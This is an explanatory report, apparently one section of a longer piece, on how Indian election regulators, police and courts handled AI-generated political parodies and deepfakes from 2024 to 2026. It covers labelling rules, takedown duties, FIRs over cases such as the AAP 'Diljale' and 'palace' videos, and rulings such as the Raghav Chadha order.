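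On a high-definition frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, a full-width label would be a strip 108 pixels deep. It would be easy to see on the *Diljale* clip and would stay on the picture when people forwarded the file on WhatsApp. The maker's name might be lost, because the Commission lets parties put it in the caption or the metadata, and both are easily lost in forwarding. The records would make it easier to establish who had made a video, which could concern a party facing police cases.

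The Commission objected more specifically to hyper-realistic material "depicting political leaders making electorally sensitive messages", as quoted in ANI's *ECI issues advisory to control misuse of AI-generated content during elections* (2025). The spoof Shah's admission that he expects to lose is such a message, though the *Diljale* scene is hardly hyper-realistic.

Storyboard18 and Business Today's *ECI mandates clear labelling of AI-generated content in political campaigns* (2025) both summarised one clause as a ban on misleading uses of a person's likeness without consent. Deccan Herald and The Morung Express' *ECI asks Bihar parties to disclose if campaign content is AI-generated* reported narrower wording, which prohibits content that is "unlawful" and that also misrepresents someone's identity, appearance or voice, without consent, in a way reasonably likely to mislead voters. Shah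 plainly gave AAP no consent. But a labelled parody that voters recognise would not mislead them, and whether it is "unlawful" depends on the same arguments about forgery and defamation. The clause therefore gives parody some protection, though the reported wording does not mention it.

The Commission invoked Article 324 this time and put the rules in force for all general elections and by-elections until further orders. The rules therefore had a firmer basis than the January advice, but the published terms still set no penalty for omitting a label.

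### The IT Rules and the 2026 state elections

The central government put separate duties on platforms. Bar and Bench (2026) reported that the IT ministry amended the rules for platforms under the Information Technology Act on 10 February 2026, with effect from 20 February. The changes cover what the ministry calls "synthetically generated information", which Business Today (2026) described as including audio, images and video. The definition covers only material that appears real. Platforms must label it, attach data about its origin and remove unlawful content within three hours of an official order, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells in *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*. The previous limit was 36 hours. Large platforms must also ask users to declare synthetic material and try to verify their answers.

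The ministry's draft proposed a 10% label, but the final, legally binding rules just require the label to be prominent and easy to notice. The 10% figure remains only in the Commission's advisory.

According to an explainer carried by LexisNexis, the final rules exempt special effects in films but prohibit deepfakes that falsely represent a real person. AAP could not safely rely on the exemption, which is meant for filmmakers, not for a party that puts a minister into someone else's film. Whether the clip "falsely" represents Shah depends on whether viewers understand it as a joke. A platform has little time to consider that when it must answer an official order within three hours, and it risks its legal immunity for users' posts if it refuses. The government whose ministers the video mocks can issue the order, so a platform could remove a parody under the amendment long before any court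 had examined it.

The Commission applied its labelling rule in the spring 2026 elections in Assam, Kerala, Tamil Nadu, Puducherry and West Bengal. Deccan Chronicle reported that Tamil Nadu's chief electoral officer, Archana Patnaik, repeated the 10% requirement to parties. In a press note of 19 April, *General Elections and bye-elections 2026* (2026), the Commission said officials had acted on more than 11,000 posts since 15 March, through removals, FIRs, clarifications and rebuttals. The total includes posts that breached the Model Code in other ways, threatened public order or spread false stories about the voting process. The Commission did not say how many of the posts involved AI or lacked a label.

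Compliance looks poor, based on the only available count. The Quint's fact-checkers found at least 19 AI-generated election videos from January to April 2026 in four of the states, several of them on official party accounts. Neither the accounts nor the platforms had labelled any of them. In July, Election Commissioner Vivek Joshi was still warning the Commission's media officers that deepfakes and synthetic content could erode trust in institutions, according to *CEC Gyanesh Kumar Urges ECI to Prevent Misinformation* (2026).

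## Telling parody from deception: other clips and later cases

A parody can also be a deepfake, since "parody" describes a clip's purpose and "deepfake" describes how it was made. Proof that someone altered a video with AI therefore does not prove that it deceived anybody. The two sides disagree about whether an ordinary viewer, perhaps watching on a phone without the original caption, would think such a clip was real, and whether a label prevents that. They also disagree about whether a clip asserts something false or only makes its target look ridiculous. Even someone who finds a video false or cruel may doubt that the police should deal with it.

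AAP and the BJP both made many AI clips during the Delhi campaign, and some were much more deceptive than the *Diljale* scene.

### Spoofs from television and film

On 29 December 2024 the BJP's Delhi account posted a one-minute scene from *Panchayat*, a comedy series about village life, with cloned voices of two actors. In the original scene the characters discuss slow progress on building village toilets, according to The Quint's *AAP, BJP Share Edited Visuals & Deepfake Videos*. In the BJP's version one character accuses AAP of fraudulently collecting people's data through registrations for two welfare schemes, and urges viewers not to sign up. AAP responded with a promotional video for the same series, altered so that its stars praised Delhi's free services.

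Both parties marked their clips as spoofs, but ThePrint's *BJP, AAP use manipulated clips of show Panchayat to target each other* reported that some users on X shared AAP's clip and asked whether The Viral Fever, which produces *Panchayat*, was endorsing the party. Faisal Malik, one of the actors, told BOOM that he had no association with AAP. The users' questions are weak evidence about labels in general, since nobody counted the confused users, and some may have been making a point about the producer rather than asking sincerely. The Quint's fact-checkers also thought the BJP's clip could easily mislead people despite its "spoof" watermark, but they gave no example of anyone it had misled.

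Detection software added little, because its results concerned how the clips were made, which neither party was hiding. TrueMedia.org's tool found substantial evidence of manipulation and of AI-generated audio in both clips. A second tool, from the Bengaluru start-up Contrails AI, found fake audio in AAP's clip but no manipulation of the picture, as one would expect if AAP had mainly replaced the soundtrack.

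A "spoof" label also doesn't apply to all of the BJP's message. The clip included a screenshot of a newspaper report that government departments had called the registrations illegal, and the BJP was serious in advising people not to register. A factual accusation needs checking even when it appears in a parody.

The BJP's film spoofs of Kejriwal are the closest match for the *Diljale* clip. In a scene from *Nayak*, a 2001 film, Anil Kapoor's character questions Kejriwal about his election promises, with Kejriwal in the place of Amrish Puri, according to Rediff's *AI Takes Over Delhi Election Campaign* (2025). Another spoof, which Rizwan described, put Kejriwal's face on Amitabh Bachchan in the best-known scene of *Deewar* (1975). Kejriwal boasts that he has a Sheeshmahal and money from the liquor scam, and asks the other man what he has. "I have BJP's guarantee," the man replies. (AAP made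 its own *Deewar* spoof, in which Bachchan's character hears that he will get free healthcare even though he owns a fridge, a television and a car.)

Hardly anyone would mistake a famous film scene for a recording of Kejriwal, but the BJP's *Deewar* clip contains a more serious accusation than AAP's *Diljale* clip. In AAP's clip Shah admits to being afraid of losing, while in the BJP's Kejriwal admits to holding the proceeds of corruption. Kejriwal was on bail at the time, and no court had convicted him. Unlike Shah, he was also a candidate, so the election law on false statements could at least apply to claims about him. The BJP could reply that viewers understood the boast as the party's own accusation in comic form, which is a good defence that AAP could use too.

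AAP kept making face-swapped videos after the January FIRs. Rizwan reported that it made a series called "BJP's Got Latent", with Kejriwal as the comedian Samay Raina and BJP candidates as contestants. The BJP had a series called "Delhi's Got Latent". Both parties evidently expected their audiences to recognize the parody.

### The Tripathi advertisement and the "palace"

AAP also posted AI material that gave viewers much less reason to suspect a joke. In late 2024 the party's Rajasthan unit shared a Facebook video in which the popular actor Pankaj Tripathi appeared to speak against the BJP. The caption was "Tell BJP people, 'I am not a fool…'".

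BOOM ran a reverse image search on still frames from the video and found the original, a public service advertisement for the National Payments Corporation of India. In it, Tripathi warns people not to give their payment PIN to strangers who promise lottery winnings. Someone had laid a clone of Tripathi's voice over parts of the soundtrack and added a "Vote for BJP" poster to a phone screen in the video. TrueMedia's voice test gave 85% confidence that AI had generated the audio. Anyone can compare the two versions, so the original is better evidence than the detector's score, which is only an estimated probability and can be wrong.

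People who knew the advertisement might have recognised AAP's version as a parody of it. Anyone else would have seen a well-known actor telling them to reject the BJP, though Tripathi had given no such advice. The clip is much more persuasive to someone who thinks it is real.

The "palace" video is a clearer case. On 27 January 2025, nine days before the vote, AAP posted footage of a luxurious building with chandeliers, expensive furniture and rows of shoes. The BJP had just shared a video about Kejriwal's "five-star palace". AAP began its caption with "Big Breaking", said the public was seeing video of the "royal palace" for the first time, and asked whether this was why the doors stayed closed to the public. The party presented the building as Modi's new residence in the Central Vista, the government's redevelopment of central New Delhi, according to Chowdhury (2025), in *AAP Shares AI-Generated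 Video As Real Visuals Of PM Modi's New Residence*.

Two groups of fact-checkers found that AI had generated the whole video. Chowdhury noticed that water flowed unnaturally in a fountain and that one shoe blended into the rack. The Deepfakes Analysis Unit, which works with BOOM, spotted the watermark of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, in the corner of the picture at two points more than two minutes in. Alt News also found the watermark, saw a kitchen tap change shape, and found that the footage did not match the official design for the residence. Both groups ran frames through a detector made by Hive. Chowdhury reported that it gave high scores to three different generators, so the watermark is far stronger evidence of which one made AAP's video.

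AAP could argue that the palace was a satirical exaggeration, a reply in kind to the BJP's attacks on Kejriwal's house. But only the extravagance of the rooms hinted at satire, and the caption suggested otherwise. Viewers who know that the building does not exist learn nothing from the video about how Modi lives, whereas the *Diljale* joke still works for people who know it is fake. The watermark was a label of sorts, but few people would have noticed it, and AAP posted the video eleven days after the Election Commission had asked for clear labels.

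The palace video was arguably not a deepfake, since the descriptions of it mention no real person doing or saying anything. Rizwan's survey of the campaign, published a week later, mentioned a police case over the film clips but none over the palace video, perhaps because nobody had complained about it.

### The Bihar Congress video

Labelling a video as AI-made can give little protection, as a case from September 2025 shows. On 10 September, the Bihar unit of the Congress party posted a 36-second animated video in which Modi dreams that his late mother, Heeraben, criticises his politics in Bihar, shortly before the state's election. The party marked the video "AI generated", and it had seven million views within four days, Scroll reported.

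Sanket Gupta, one of the two complainants against AAP in January, filed a complaint at the same police station, North Avenue, alleging that the video maligned Modi and violated "law, morality and women's dignity". The Tribune's *FIR over AI-generated video by Congress on PM Modi, his late mother* reports that police registered an FIR on 13 September against unnamed persons for forgery, using a forged record as genuine, intentional insult, defamation and conspiracy. The Statesman's *BJP files FIR against Congress over alleged deepfake video targeting PM Modi* gives a different list, possibly taken from Gupta's complaint, which includes computer impersonation and the data protection act.

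The forgery allegations are weaker here than in the AAP case. The video shows a dream, which nobody could have filmed, and the party labelled it "AI generated" rather than using it as a genuine record. Gupta objected mainly to the use of a dead woman, who he said was no longer alive to defend her honour. Defamation law does cover the dead, if the imputation would have harmed their reputation in life and the maker intends to hurt their family. But Pawan Khera, the Congress's head of publicity, asked where the disrespect was in a mother trying to teach her son to do the right thing. That is a fair reply on defamation, because scolding her son does not obviously harm a mother's reputation, but it does not make the video less distasteful to people who object to putting words in her mouth.

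On 17 September the Patna High Court told the respondents in a separate civil petition not to circulate the video until further orders. The bench relied on the constitutional rights to dignity and equality, and held provisionally that "humiliating a sizeable class of persons" was unacceptable in a constitutional democracy, according to SCC Online's *AI generated video of PM Modi*. The class the judges meant is unclear, since the video showed one man and his mother. Their reported reasons do not depend on whether anyone believed the video. The order probably had little effect, because the Bihar Congress had deleted the video after the backlash, according to Patna Press' *Patna HC Cracks Down on Congress AI Video Targeting PM Modi’s Mother* (2025). The court listed the petition again for 15 October, but no final ruling or outcome of the police case has been reported.

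### Altered speeches and news footage

The BJP had a much stronger complaint in November 2026. After Nitin Nabin, the party's national president, spoke in Chandigarh on 22 November, a video spread in which he appeared to make controversial remarks about China, Pakistan, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and the Tejas, an Indian fighter aircraft. The BJP said someone had used AI to alter the recording, and that the result looked like a television news agency's coverage of the speech. Delhi Police's cyber unit registered an FIR, according to IANS's *Delhi Police lodge case over AI-generated video of BJP chief Nitin Nabin* (2026). The police relied on the BNS, but Webindia123's *Delhi Police registers case over fake video of BJP president Nitin Nabin* (2026) does not name the sections. On 24 November the police were still investigating and had announced no forensic result.

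Harsh Malhotra, the Delhi BJP president, argued that political opposition was natural in a democracy, but that freedom of expression could not justify fabricating a leader's speech and circulating it as genuine. If the BJP is right about the recording, his argument is sound. The speech was real, the setting was plausible, and no film character or absurd plot would show viewers that the clip had been altered. By the same reasoning, the *Diljale* clip should be lawful unless AAP circulated it as a genuine conversation.

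Police in states governed by other parties have also opened cases over fake news footage. In November 2025, police in Bengaluru, in Congress-governed Karnataka, booked an Instagram user over an AI video, styled as a news broadcast, of the deputy chief minister pushing the chief minister. OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Video Targets Indian Politicians, FIR Filed* (2025) recorded the case. AAP took a similar position when it was the target. In Punjab, which it governed, police registered an FIR against a man in Canada over an allegedly fabricated video of Bhagwant Mann, and an AAP member of parliament accused the BJP of orchestrating the campaign, according to New Kerala's *BJP's Fake Video Plot*.

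An older case is harder to classify. In 2024 police in Gujarat booked a man for sharing a video in which Nirmala Sitharaman, India's finance minister, seemed to tell reporters that GST, the goods and services tax, stood for "Gopaniya Soochna Tax", or confidential information tax, and to ask citizens to respect the government's privacy. The original was by a content creator who posts satire, according to Scroll's *Gujarat Police register FIR over parody deepfake video of Nirmala Sitharaman*. Viewers of the original could see a comedian, but once the minister's likeness replaced hers, only the ridiculous lines indicated that the video was a parody. Gujarat's home minister called the video deceptive and Scroll called it satirical, and both descriptions are reasonable.

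People who share a fake video may themselves believe it is real. In November 2026 Delhi Police registered an FIR after the lawyer Prashant Bhushan allegedly shared a doctored video of Sergey Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, criticising India. The foreign ministry's fact-checkers called it fake. The listed offences include forgery and using a forged record as genuine, so the case against Bhushan would depend heavily on what he knew, or had reason to believe, when he posted the video. Webindia123's report mentions no evidence on that point.

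### The Kerala case

On 25 March 2026, during Kerala's election campaign, an X user posted a 77-second AI video about Modi and Gyanesh Kumar, the Chief Election Commissioner. It referred to a letter that the Election Commission sent to parties in 2019, which carried the seal of the BJP's Kerala unit. The Commission called this a clerical error. Kerala police registered an FIR against the user and X that night, The Wire reported. They alleged forgery, public mischief, intentional insult, identity theft and an attempt to influence an election, and claimed that the user intended to cause riots.

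The Wire did not describe what Modi and Kumar did or said in the video, so it is hard to judge whether viewers would have taken it as real. The allegation about riots seems far-fetched for a video about a seal on a letter. Pinarayi Vijayan, then Kerala's chief minister, called the case a move to block criticism. He said the police were acting on the Commission's direction and were no longer under his control. The Commission had ordered police to take down misleading news about the letter, so it was directing action over criticism of itself. Its interest was more direct than Shah's in the AAP case. The video was still online on the evening of 26 March, and no outcome has been reported.

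### The Delhi High Court's order on Raghav Chadha

The most useful ruling for AAP came from a suit by one of its former politicians. Raghav Chadha and several other AAP members of parliament defected to the BJP in 2026. Chadha then sued unknown users and social media platforms over posts that included AI-made videos and images. Some portrayed him as having "sold himself for money", according to IANS's *Delhi HC reserves order on Raghav Chadha’s interim plea*. He wanted the court to bar any use of his face, voice or manner of speaking in synthetic media for a "commercial, political, or malicious purpose", which would have covered almost any AI parody of him.

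Justice Subramonium Prasad of the Delhi High Court saw no case about personality rights, which protect people against unauthorised exploitation of their identity. Chadha's lawyer dropped that claim and argued only defamation. In *Raghav Chadha versus Ashok Kumar John Doe and Ors* (1 July 2026), Prasad examined 52 items and ordered platforms to take down six within two weeks and give Chadha details of the accounts behind them. He wrote that the six were explicit, "profane and vulgar in nature", and went beyond harmless satire. He left the other 46 online. Most of the material was satire about Chadha's political decisions, which politicians had to tolerate.

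Prasad drew the line at vulgarity and harm to dignity, although news coverage presented his order as separating satire from defamatory deepfakes. He did not ask whether viewers would believe any of the items or identify which of them used AI. He refused to endorse deepfakes that harm a person's dignity, but accepted that AI "has become an instrument for voicing opinions". The order describes none of the 52 items, so other judges will find it hard to apply the distinction to a new clip. A polite and convincing fake of a politician announcing a policy would also fall outside it, because the clip would not be vulgar.

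The *Diljale* clip would probably pass Prasad's test, because it is about an election and nothing in its reported dialogue is explicit. But the order is only interim, and it comes from a civil suit by the person the posts mocked. A month later, the Bombay High Court was more receptive to a politician. It ordered Meta, X and Google to remove AI-generated content targeting Nitin Gadkari, a Union minister, and his family over the government's ethanol fuel policy. It called the material highly objectionable, according to OECD's *Bombay High Court Orders Removal of AI-Generated Deepfake Content Targeting Nitin Gadkari* (2026).

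### Ridicule and the police

Prasad also quoted *Kartar Singh v. State of Punjab* (1956), a Supreme Court decision that bears on the AAP case. Protesters had shouted slogans that the judges agreed defamed two ministers. The court held that redress was a personal matter for the ministers, and that the authorities "could not take the cudgels on their behalf" unless the slogans threatened state security or public order. The judges were interpreting a particular public order law, so the decision does not prevent a forgery case. But its reasoning counts against using the police when the main injury is to a minister's reputation and the minister has not complained.

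Digital-rights lawyers worry more about the combined effect of these powers. In July 2026 the Software Freedom Law Center in India (SFLC.in, 2026) objected to reports that a Delhi Police team was scanning platforms for "objectionable, abusive, and offensive" content and sending removal notices. The center called the removals arbitrary and unconstitutional. A post can be objectionable, abusive or offensive without deceiving anyone, so a team using those criteria could remove an honest parody as easily as a fake. After the Supreme Court moved to regulate comedians' and influencers' speech in 2025, the media lawyer Apar Gupta warned that the ruling could discourage satire, according to Global Voices' *India's top court moves to regulate comedians and influencers' speech* (2025).

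The opposing legal argument is that parody is not a complete defence. *Deepfake regulation*, a commentary on the legal site SCC Online, interprets the case law as protecting satire broadly unless it is defamatory or obscene. This is an accurate statement of the law, and a convincing fake can do harm long before its target wins a civil suit. But these points better support quick action against the Nabin video or the "palace" than a criminal case over a film scene.

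Public criticism is sometimes enough to get a clip removed. In August 2026 the Punjab BJP's official account posted an AI video of Bhagwant Mann being slapped. The party deleted it after an outcry, and its state president, Kewal Singh Dhillon, tried to distance himself from the post, according to NDTV's *Punjab BJP Deletes AI Video Showing Bhagwant Mann Being Slapped*.
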